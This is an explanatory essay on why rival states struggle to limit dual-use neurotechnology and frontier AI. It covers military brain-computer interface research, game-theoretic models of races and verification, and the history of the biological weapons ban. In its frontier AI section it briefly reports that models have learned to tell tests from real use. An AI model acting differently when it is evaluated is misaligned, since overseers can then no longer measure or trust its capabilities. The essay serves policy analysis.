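# Coordination problems in governing dual-use neurotechnology and AI across nations

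## What neurotechnology and AI are, and what makes them dual-use

Neurotechnology consists of tools that record, interact with or alter the activity of the nervous system. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as writing programs or reading medical scans. Both are dual-use, meaning they serve legitimate civilian purposes as well as military, coercive or criminal ones. A headset that warns lorry drivers when they are drowsy can do the same for bomber pilots. An AI model that helps engineers find and repair security flaws in a hospital's software can also help a thief find those flaws. Governments want the benefits of these tools and fear what their rivals will do with them, but they have agreed on few binding limits for either technology.

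### Neurotechnology, from implants to headbands

*Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides neurotechnology by function into sensing, stimulation and interfacing (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025).

Sensing means picking up electrical, chemical or metabolic signals from the nervous system. The common non-surgical method is electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Muse, a consumer headband, uses EEG to give its wearer feedback during meditation. Stimulation means delivering electricity, magnetism, light or ultrasound to neural tissue to change its activity. In deep brain stimulation, for example, implanted electrodes send pulses that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Interfacing means linking the nervous system to an outside machine, mainly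 through a brain–computer interface (BCI), which turns brain signals into commands for a device. Some BCIs also send signals back to the brain. The best-known BCI implant comes from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, and Marine Corps Times describes trial patients who cannot move or speak using it to type words they imagine.

Some neurotechnology is already ordinary medicine. More than 700,000 people have cochlear implants, which restore hearing by electrical stimulation, according to *Neurotechnologies* (Chavarriaga, Rickli and Mantellassi, 2023). Headbands, earbuds and wristbands that anyone can buy are at the other end of the range. Electrodes that surgeons thread close to the brain through a blood vessel, without opening the skull, fall between the two.

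Implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) give a cleaner signal than wearable ones, but they require surgery and can shift inside the body afterwards. Wearables avoid both problems but are less accurate. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025*, the summary of a conference held in Geneva that November, distinguishes active BCIs, which the user deliberately controls, from passive ones, which monitor states such as attention or fatigue. Active BCIs that don't require surgery remain "slow, noisy and inaccurate". No BCI can decode complex thoughts. Researchers have inferred what a person has seen and decoded inner speech, but only in the laboratory.

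Market estimates are a poor guide to how fast this will change, because they differ so much that they must be measuring different things. UNIDIR relays a forecast of about $329 million for wearables and $19 million for brain implants by 2034, while Marine Corps Times puts the BCI market at $3 billion already.

### What armed forces are trying

The US Defense Department has funded this kind of brain research since at least the 1970s. Besides treating wounded soldiers, today's military projects mostly concern fatigue, training and drone control.

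The US Air Force is paying Neurable, a consumer neurotechnology company, $1.2 million to study whether headphones with electrodes can track service members' cognitive fitness, as Sternstein reported in *AI-powered military neurotech* (2026). According to Neurable's award record, *PRISM (Persistent Readiness Insight & Sensing for Mission optimization)* (2025), the company will pair EEG headphones that it already sells to the public, for off-duty hours, with a military hearing-protection headset for duty. It will then write algorithms that estimate attention, stress, mental fatigue and signs of mild brain injury. The project is a clear example of dual use because half of the system is a retail product.

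Such projects are still far from use in a real cockpit, as a test at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory shows. Feltman, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a Commercial EEG System Beneath the Aviator's Helmet*, fitted EEG electrodes under the helmets of three helicopter pilots, who each flew a simulator for an hour with each of two helmet liners. The signal was usable with both liners, but both caused significant discomfort by the end of the hour, and the researchers advised against wearing the equipment for more than 30 minutes in future studies. They found no published study in which anyone had successfully recorded EEG in helicopter flight.

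China's air force has similar interests. At a conference in Xi'an in November 2026, Yang Liu of the Air Force Medical University described brief electrical stimulation through the skull, between or after missions, to relieve pilots' mental fatigue. The same event featured a system that scores pilots' attention in training. These details come from *New BCI and neuromodulation technologies help military pilots combat mental fatigue* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times that gives no number of pilots or units. The attention system uses eye-tracking and unspecified physiological data, so it may rely less on brain signals than the headline suggests.

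Mantellassi and Madziwa rank controlling uncrewed vehicles among the most probable military uses of BCIs, and say it would complicate the argument over human control of weapons. In September 2026 the startup NeuroDoctrine had an operator in Manchester fly three small commercial drones with an EEG headband. According to Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026), calibrating the headband to a new person takes about six hours, and NeuroDoctrine has published no test data behind its claims of 98% accuracy and more than 500 machines per operator. Flying three drones in a courtyard shows that such control is possible, but it is very weak evidence that a frightened operator could control a swarm in combat despite jamming.

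UNIDIR finds that armed forces in many countries are pursuing this research, but that it consists largely of laboratory work, experiments and limited testing rather than operational deployment. The institute expects the first realistic uses in rehabilitation, recruitment and training, and it expects special operations forces to adopt the devices before other troops do. The Neurable award is consistent with that expectation, since one of its two named customers is the Air Force's special operations command. Other ideas in the literature are much more speculative. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe one of them, that commanders could steer a soldier's emotions through an implant, as speculative.

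### Frontier AI

AI is more mature than military neurotechnology, which is still at an early stage. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, where general-purpose models are those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. As of December 2026, however, the best models often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a November assessment from the independent evaluator METR, adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One reason measurement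 is difficult is that models have learned to distinguish tests from real use, which Bengio and colleagues had already noted. A treaty that limited models' capabilities would need a way to measure them.

Developers need compute, data, algorithms and people to build these models. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, or the number of calculations they perform. The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10^26 calculations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. A machine performing a trillion calculations a second would need about three million years to do that many. Someone can copy a data set or an algorithm in minutes, and researchers take their know-how with them when they move to jobs abroad. But chips are physical objects that have to be made in a factory and powered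 somewhere, which is why so many proposals for limiting AI begin with them.

Governments already treat commercial AI models as a security matter. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 only after a preview limited to "trusted partners", which the US government had requested so that it could assess the model's capabilities. Earlier that year, the government had directed Anthropic, a rival developer, to restrict access to two models because of what they could do in cyber operations, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks recount in *AISN #77* (2026). Several companies also added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues.

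### How each technology advances the other

A BCI depends on AI to interpret brain signals. Electrodes record a faint signal mixed with noise from muscles, blinks and the equipment. Software removes as much of the noise as it can, and a trained model, the decoder, matches the remaining pattern to an intention, such as "move the cursor left". The system sends that command to a cursor, a prosthetic arm or a drone. Better models improve the filtering and decoding without any change to the electrodes, so a software update can make a headset more capable. A regulation that covers the headset but not the decoder therefore misses much of what makes the headset useful.

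Early AI borrowed from brain science, which gave artificial neural networks their name, but neurotechnology now contributes far less to AI than it receives. UNIDIR expects neurotechnology to speed up AI again by supplying rich sets of neural data, meaning recordings of nervous-system activity and what analysts infer from them, and by tying people more closely to AI systems. This is plausible, but UNIDIR states it only as a general expectation and names no frontier model that has gained from such data.

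These benefits come with risks. Chavarriaga and colleagues point out that brain research has drawn mostly on people in rich countries, so a decoder may work less well for everyone else. Researchers once believed they could make brain scans anonymous to protect privacy, but according to UNIDIR, advances in AI increasingly allow others to link the patterns in a scan back to a named person.

### Three kinds of wrong hands

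Officials who want to keep a technology out of the wrong hands may have quite different hands in mind.

The "wrong hands" may be those of a rival state. Mantellassi and Madziwa warn of an "enhancement race", in which governments that fear falling behind adopt military neurotechnology with fewer safeguards than they would like. Each government trusts itself with the technology and sees its rivals as the danger.

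The concern may be misuse by a non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation or a criminal gang. As devices become cheap and common on the open market, such a group could repurpose them or tamper with the data they produce. AI can be even easier to obtain, because some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run or modify. Rival governments have some shared interest in stopping such groups, but not in stopping one another.

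Dual use can also mean that a government turns the technology on its own people. Chavarriaga and colleagues state that China has begun using neurotechnology devices on its citizens to improve their task performance, and that its government can collect brain data in the process. They make this claim in one sentence of a short policy paper and don't say how many people are involved, so it is better read as a warning sign than as a measure of how common the practice is. Soldiers in every country are exposed to this risk. UNIDIR notes that refusal is difficult inside a hierarchy, so a recruit's consent to neural monitoring means rather little.

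A remedy for one of these dangers can be useless against another. If two rival countries agreed not to put brain-computer interfaces in fighter aircraft, police in either country could keep scanning suspects' brains.

### Is "dual-use" the right label?

*The Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) argues that the "dual-use" label, which divides the world into civilian and military, no longer matches how states behave. Armies do homeland security, and defence agencies fund university research. Interrogation with a brain scanner might never involve a soldier. The article therefore urges regulators to name specific harmful uses in the political, security, intelligence and military domains.

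Its examples illustrate the scheme. A 2015 experiment found that weak electrical stimulation of the brain reduced people's implicit bias against outsiders. A government that tried to use such a technique to shift attitudes towards a minority or a protest movement would be putting it to political use. Incapacitating a crowd with chemicals that act on the nervous system is a security use. Lie detection by brain scan is an intelligence use, though nobody has shown that it works reliably outside the laboratory. A single soldier directing several distant robots through an implant is a military use.

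The article also criticises the habit of regulating research by its intended use. The European Union required its Human Brain Project, a large research programme, to focus exclusively on civil applications. Such a rule binds the funded scientists but not someone who reads their published results ten years later.

Much of this is right, and the older sense of "dual-use" did leave out coercion at home. But trade rules, including any for BCIs, need a test that officials can apply before export, when nobody yet knows what the buyer will do. The label provides one, and a list of harmful uses cannot. Under the European Commission's definition, an item is dual-use if it *can* serve both civil and military purposes, which a licensing officer can check by looking at the item. A list of harmful uses would also still require someone to decide which uses are acceptable within each domain. The article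 acknowledges that some political uses, such as better anti-smoking campaigns, raise few ethical concerns, and governments that disagree about protest will disagree about where to draw the line. It seems sensible for officials to use the label to decide which items to watch and the list to decide which uses to forbid.

### Five questions for any limit

The answers to five questions determine whether a limit on either technology holds, and the same questions apply to a treaty, a licensing rule and a threat.

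1. Who could break it?
2. Can an outsider tell forbidden use from permitted use?
3. What can anyone inspect?
4. What does a cheat lose?
5. What has happened under the limit or, if nobody has tried it, what would probably happen?

Suppose states agreed to ban the electrical stimulation of combat pilots' brains. Any air force with a clinic could break the ban. An inspector would learn little from the equipment, since doctors use similar devices to treat depression, and a short session before a flight would leave few traces beyond the clinic's own records. A state caught cheating would lose only some reputation unless the parties had agreed on a penalty. The fifth answer would be a guess, because UNIDIR finds that international efforts to govern neurotechnology have so far not considered its military use.

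## Why rival states struggle to agree on restraint

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains simply why two governments can both want a limit and still fail to keep one. In this example, two rival states could each develop a military technology, such as electrical stimulation for combat pilots. Each can either show restraint, by forgoing the technology, or race to develop it. In the table, the first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's. The numbers are invented, and for now only their order matters.

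| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rival states face a prisoner's dilemma when each prefers racing alone (a payoff of 5, say) to mutual restraint (3), mutual restraint to a race between both (1), and a race between both to restraining alone (0). State A then does better by racing whether B restrains (5 against 3) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3. Promises don't help, because a state gains by breaking its own promise whether or not it believes the other's.

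The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. In this game, each state does best under joint restraint, followed by racing alone, both racing, and restraining alone. Suppose these outcomes pay 5, 3, 1 and 0. Neither state gains by cheating on a partner it trusts, but fear that the other will race can still stop them from agreeing. A government should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in three. If restraining alone means losing a war, with a payoff of, say, −10 instead of 0, the government needs to be about 85% sure.

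Whether two governments face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on what they believe about the technology. One example is superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. If officials think a race to build it would probably end in disaster even for the winner, they are in a stag hunt, where each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. Hotlines and data exchanges may then be enough to reassure a government that fears its rival will race. If officials think the winner would dominate the world, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A government then has a reason to cheat even when it feels sure of its rival's restraint, so a deal needs penalties.

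### What slow detection does to a deal

Governments deal with each other year after year, which gives them something to lose by cheating. Let δ (delta) be the weight that a government puts on the next period relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a benefit next period is worth nine tenths of the same benefit now. Suppose that cheating goes unseen for k periods, and that the other side then ends cooperation for good. A state that keeps its word gets C in every period, while a cheat gets T for k periods and R ever after. Keeping the deal pays at least as well as cheating when

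C/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k R/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ^k ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. If the rival notices cheating after one period, restraint holds when δ is at least 0.50. If noticing takes four periods, δ must be at least 0.84, and if it takes twelve, at least 0.94. A government whose δ is 0.7 would keep the deal if its rival could catch it after one period, but would cheat if the rival needed two, because 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, which is below one half. Slower detection can therefore end a deal even when neither government has changed its aims. Political insecurity has a similar effect, since a leader who expects to lose office soon has less reason to protect future cooperation.

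The formula assumes that a violation is punished as soon as it is discovered, but a government may discover one and do nothing. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it puts the arms control process first. Years spent arguing about a response would then count towards k, as do the years before discovery. This is a fair warning about some treaties, but it doesn't describe every case. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Iraq had suspended years earlier.

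Worse, the cheat may gain something that punishment can't take away. In the formula, both sides return to R after discovery, so the secret work brings no lasting gain. But if a breakout (a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to restraint) leaves the cheat permanently better off than under the deal, no value of δ below 1 is high enough to sustain it. The deal then depends on whether the other side can respond before the advantage becomes decisive. This problem is central to the agreement game for AI in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*.

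### Inspectors who see too much

States could detect cheating sooner by letting inspectors in, and inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race, yet states rarely accept them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspections close enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period, a secret effort to arm costs something and succeeds with probability λ. Success reveals itself, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. If the effort fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the watched state complies if

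[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × (value of the deal) ≥ λ × (gain from arming) − (cost of the effort).

The faster a state can arm in secret, the more reliably its rival must be able to detect the effort to deter it. In an invented example, the deal is worth 4, the gain from arming is 20 and the cost of arming is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, a detection rate of about 17% is enough to deter it. Doubling the chance of success to 20% raises the required detection rate to about 69%.

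This gives a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because what inspectors learn can help their government win a war, and if they learn enough, that government would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. The watching state would know about any cheating at once and could respond just as well as it could without a deal.

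Iraq in the 1990s was a severe case of this trade-off. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the hiding would also learn about his security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to that office and to the presidential palaces, and American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

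Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could see the work. They never agreed on similar limits for armies and air forces. Checking those would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

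Better inspection methods can sometimes ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles. To verify it, inspectors used a sensor at a factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

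The historical evidence is persuasive, but Coe and Vaynman selected the cases. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries, which shows that the cases are important but not that the trade-off caused the spending. Politics also matters. According to a summary by New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), finds that uncertainty after a change of leader or during unrest can make arms control possible.

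For AI, the trade-off between transparency and security looks severe wherever an inspector has to examine code or a model's parameters, since a rival's spies want the same things. A neutral inspectorate could help, but only if each side believed the other had not infiltrated it, and the experience of weapons inspections in Iraq suggests that this trust would be hard to establish.

### Telling military from civilian use

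A technology's characteristics affect how much inspection a limit needs and how much harm inspection does. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify weapons technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether the military and civilian versions follow the same development path, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors examining a widely used technology are likely to learn about many other things too.

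The two scales give four combinations, and the pair's study of 24 technologies finds a different record of agreements for each.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits, with few problems of telling uses apart | Warships, aircraft, tanks: limits, with inspection restricted or absent |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: limits, with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: hardly any limits |

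Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies where states need intrusive inspections to detect cheating but can't tolerate what those inspections would reveal. Satellites entered this category during the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans refused. By then satellites also served many branches of the armed forces and the economy. The Reagan administration concluded in 1984 that the disclosures needed for verification could create "an unacceptable risk". The only treaty covering a technology in the dead zone is the ban on biological weapons, which has no proper system of verification.

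A technology can also become easier to limit over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, but a few years later they agreed to limit missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets had changed. Military missiles had moved into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch sites, so American analysts could tell them apart. Both explanations could be true, but the second is more useful for newer technologies because it means that governments can build and deploy their equipment in ways that make a limit easier to check.

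The 24 technologies do not include AI or BCIs, because the data set excludes technologies that only enable or improve other weapons. Where AI and BCIs belong on the two scales is therefore a matter of judgement.

Military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI. The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, the evidence of its purpose is in software, and converting it from one use to the other may take only new instructions. AI is also spreading through both armed forces and economies. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, although states could then respond only after the damage was done.

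This conclusion does not apply to every possible limit on AI. Inspectors would have to work out what a model is for to enforce a ban on military models, but not to enforce a ban on training runs above a certain size. Coe and Vaynman note that in the 1920s the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to verify but would have meant giving up cars. A ban on all large training runs would likewise be easier to verify than a ban on military ones, but it would cost the civilian economy much more.

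Military BCIs are also hard to distinguish from civilian ones, though the technology is not yet widely integrated. The electrodes, amplifiers and decoding methods in a patient's device can also serve a drone operator, and Neurable's Air Force system is partly a retail product. A BCI wired into a cockpit would be easier to recognise as military, but an inspector would have to get into the cockpit to see it. On integration, Mantellassi and Madziwa say the technology is used primarily in medicine and that military use is still in its infancy. That puts BCIs closer to nuclear material than to drones. A major difference is that headsets can be made without the big, conspicuous plants needed to make nuclear material.

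In *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, Carter (2026) places neurotechnology in the dead zone already. She notes that software that restores a patient's speech could also serve an interrogator. This is a good argument that the uses are hard to tell apart, but the dead zone also requires wide integration, which Carter mostly predicts rather than demonstrates. If BCIs do become widespread in armies and offices, she will be right. Until then, states have a chance to agree on inspections that they may later find intolerable.

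### When one bad actor is enough

The discussion so far has covered only two states, but many governments, companies and laboratories can work on AI or neurotechnology. Suppose that 20 independent actors each have a 1% chance per year of causing a serious misuse. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Over ten years, it rises to about 87%. A treaty that made ten of the actors perfectly safe would still leave a risk of nearly 10% a year from the other ten. This is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful member of the group.

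The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If all 20 actors rely on the same supplier's safeguards, years with no misuse become more common for a given risk per actor, but a single flaw can lead to many misuses at once. The calculation's importance also depends on how much harm one actor can do. Someone who tampers with a headset mainly endangers its wearer, and Mantellassi and Madziwa regard weapons that degrade the thinking of whole groups as speculative. Releasing a sufficiently dangerous open-weight AI model would be a much clearer case of one actor causing widespread harm, because nobody can recall the copies.

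Harmful research can be released even when everyone involved means well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Five laboratories, for example, might each be able to publish a discovery that would do slightly more harm than good, and each might estimate the effect honestly but with some error. If the true harm is one unit and the errors have a standard deviation of one unit, each laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do good. The chance that at least one of the five makes this mistake is 58%, and it takes only one to release the discovery. The risk grows with the number of laboratories because the most optimistic one determines the outcome.

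"The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends that when each member of a group can act alone, members defer to the group's collective judgement, for example by releasing something only if most of them favour it. This is sensible for colleagues with similar aims, but it helps much less between rival states, which may suspect that an appeal for caution is an attempt to hold them back.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, as nuclear bombs might have been if anyone could have built one from household materials. He hypothesised that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition, in which it has little capacity for preventing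 crime or for global governance, and people's motives vary enough that some would cause destruction if they could.

His possible remedies include much stronger preventive policing and global governance. To illustrate an extreme version, he imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while AI looked for signs of a forbidden project. He offered this as a thought experiment and acknowledged that such a system could help a despot.

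The main objection to global surveillance is that a government that sees every plot is very hard to remove, and the people operating the system would be best placed to escape it. False alarms would be another burden. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a million, about 8,000 innocent people would come under suspicion every day. Nor has anyone shown that future technology will be dangerous enough to justify the permanent loss of privacy.

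Global surveillance is also a poor answer to rivalry between states, because the rivals would have to agree to it first. The United States and China would each have to let an international system watch their weapons scientists at work. That would be the most intrusive form of inspection, and it would make the trade-off between transparency and security most severe.

### Does it help rivals to know where they stand?

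States that won't stop racing might still race more carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, where each can gain speed by skimping on safety. According to its abstract, the danger can increase when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, when they have more information about one another.

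The reason is clearest in a model of two competitors who know each other's capability. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. The better performer always wins, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Enmity is the share of the prize's value that a competitor loses when its rival wins safely. The leader's best choice of safety is its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.45, the leader chooses safety of 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. If the rivals discover that they are equally capable, the lead is zero and so is the safety they choose.

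Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the better performer always wins. In their model, a state with performance a beats a rival with performance b with probability

e^(ma) / (e^(ma) + e^(mb)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is low, luck matters a great deal. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and over 99% at m = 50. Cutting safety to gain a small lead is therefore hardly worthwhile in a race that depends on luck, and very tempting in a decisive one.

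When states know each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and relax, while others find that they are close and take more risks. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. States that don't even know their own capability are never in more danger than those that know only their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

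Emery-Xu and colleagues' model doesn't settle whether the United States and China should keep their AI progress secret or publish it. It has two states that choose once, can't negotiate, and suffer equally from any disaster. In its basic version, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Models with other assumptions reach different results. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a state that is behind waits to deploy until it catches up, provided that it is weak or the rivalry is moderate. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that model, a larger gap between bitter enemies makes the race more dangerous. In their own model, a large gap makes the race safer if both sides can see it.

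The historical support is also thin, consisting of a few cases chosen as illustrations. One is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 long-range missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States raced because it wrongly believed it was behind. But it had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after learning it was ahead. A model in which a large, known lead makes states relax doesn't explain that buildup.

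Some scholars think that talk of a race adds to the danger. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of racing could encourage governments to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder, even if nobody was racing yet. The history of the first atomic bomb gives their argument some support. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, and Albert Einstein, quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." The warning seems especially relevant to military neurotechnology, where people have predicted an "enhancement race" well before any device could win a battle.

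Avoiding talk of a race won't stop a rival that is actually developing the technology. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides race whatever anyone says, but in a stag hunt, what governments say can affect whether they race. With the payoffs given earlier, a government that thinks its rival is 40% likely to show restraint should show restraint too. If speeches about a race lower that estimate to 30%, it should race.

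## The bans on biological and chemical weapons, and drugs that act on the brain

Rival states agreed twice in the late twentieth century to give up weapons based on sciences that medicine and industry also need. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1993. Nearly every country has joined both, and the two bans use almost the same legal formula. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, so comparing the two gives some idea of what inspection adds to a ban on dual-use technology. The chemical treaty has also produced the closest thing to an international ruling on weapons that act on the brain.

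### Banning a purpose instead of a list

Both treaties use a general-purpose criterion, a rule that bans substances by intended purpose instead of by a fixed list. A list would go out of date as soon as a chemist made something new, and many of the substances on it would have innocent uses. Under Article I of the BWC, states may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, or equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile ends. A vaccine maker may keep a flask of anthrax bacteria, but an army that fills a warehouse with dried anthrax spores breaks the treaty.

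The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) doesn't list specific microbes, so its ban covers pathogens that nobody has designed yet. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, reports that the chair of the August 2026 talks warned about AI that designs viruses not previously seen in nature. The treaty already bans those viruses as weapons.

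These bans are difficult to apply because somebody has to judge purpose. Quantity is a useful clue for chemical weapons, since an army needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight with, but a much poorer one for biological weapons. A bacterium that divides every half hour can become a trillion bacteria in 20 hours, so a state doesn't need a stockpile if it has a seed culture and the kind of fermenters found in vaccine factories.

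The BWC has no inspectors to make that judgement. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China and the United States each have a veto. In 1986 the parties also agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, but only about half of them send one.

Governments accepted such a weak treaty partly because few generals valued germ weapons, which act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops. The United States had already renounced its germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union would not have accepted foreign inspectors.

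### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three custodians, along with the United States and Britain. Within about two years of signing, its leaders created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug-making organisation that served as cover for a greatly enlarged weapons programme. By some estimates, the whole programme employed up to about 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s. Its scientists worked on diseases including plague, smallpox and anthrax. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax agent in wartime.

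In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the plant and said so in 1980, but could not prove it. Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated in the city in 1992. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they mapped where the victims had lived and worked, and found that most of them had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the plant.

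The scale of the programme came out through a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in 1989. British and American officials pressed the Soviet leadership in private and visited four sites in 1991. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the programme in 1992, the year Alibek left for the United States. Russia then agreed to further visits, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s before any foreigner had inspected the military laboratories.

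Biopreparat therefore operated for about fifteen years before the West learned what it was. Under the invented payoffs used earlier for repeated games, a government facing such a delay in detection would comply only if it valued each year's payoff at more than 95% of the previous year's. The punishment was also mild. Washington and London kept the matter quiet to avoid weakening the reformers in Moscow, and no state complained to the Security Council. The Soviet Union lost almost nothing by cheating, which supports the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint that Washington is slow to act on violations.

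The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff and would have been hard to hide from regular inspectors. The teams that visited in 1991 noticed a good deal that their hosts could not explain. A smaller programme would be easier to hide. UN inspectors in Iraq had some of the most intrusive powers ever granted, yet they needed four years to extract an admission that Iraq had made biological weapons. The decisive clue came from import records, which showed that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used.

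### Why the verification protocol collapsed in 2001

From 1995 the BWC's members negotiated a protocol that would have given the treaty an inspectorate. By spring 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would have visited declared sites chosen at random and could have investigated suspected violations.

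In July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected both the draft protocol and the approach behind it. He argued that it would not catch cheats. Weapons work can be done in a small, undeclared building with ordinary equipment, so inspectors could visit every declared site and wrongly conclude that a country was complying. He also said the protocol would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". With its large biodefence programme and leading drug industry, the United States had more to reveal than most countries. Washington also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on biological equipment, which some developing countries wanted to loosen.

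That September the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and had used commercially available parts to build a small plant that could have made germs. Officials said the projects were legal and meant to assess threats. Foreign inspectors might well have disagreed, which made the trade-off between transparency and security acute. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year.

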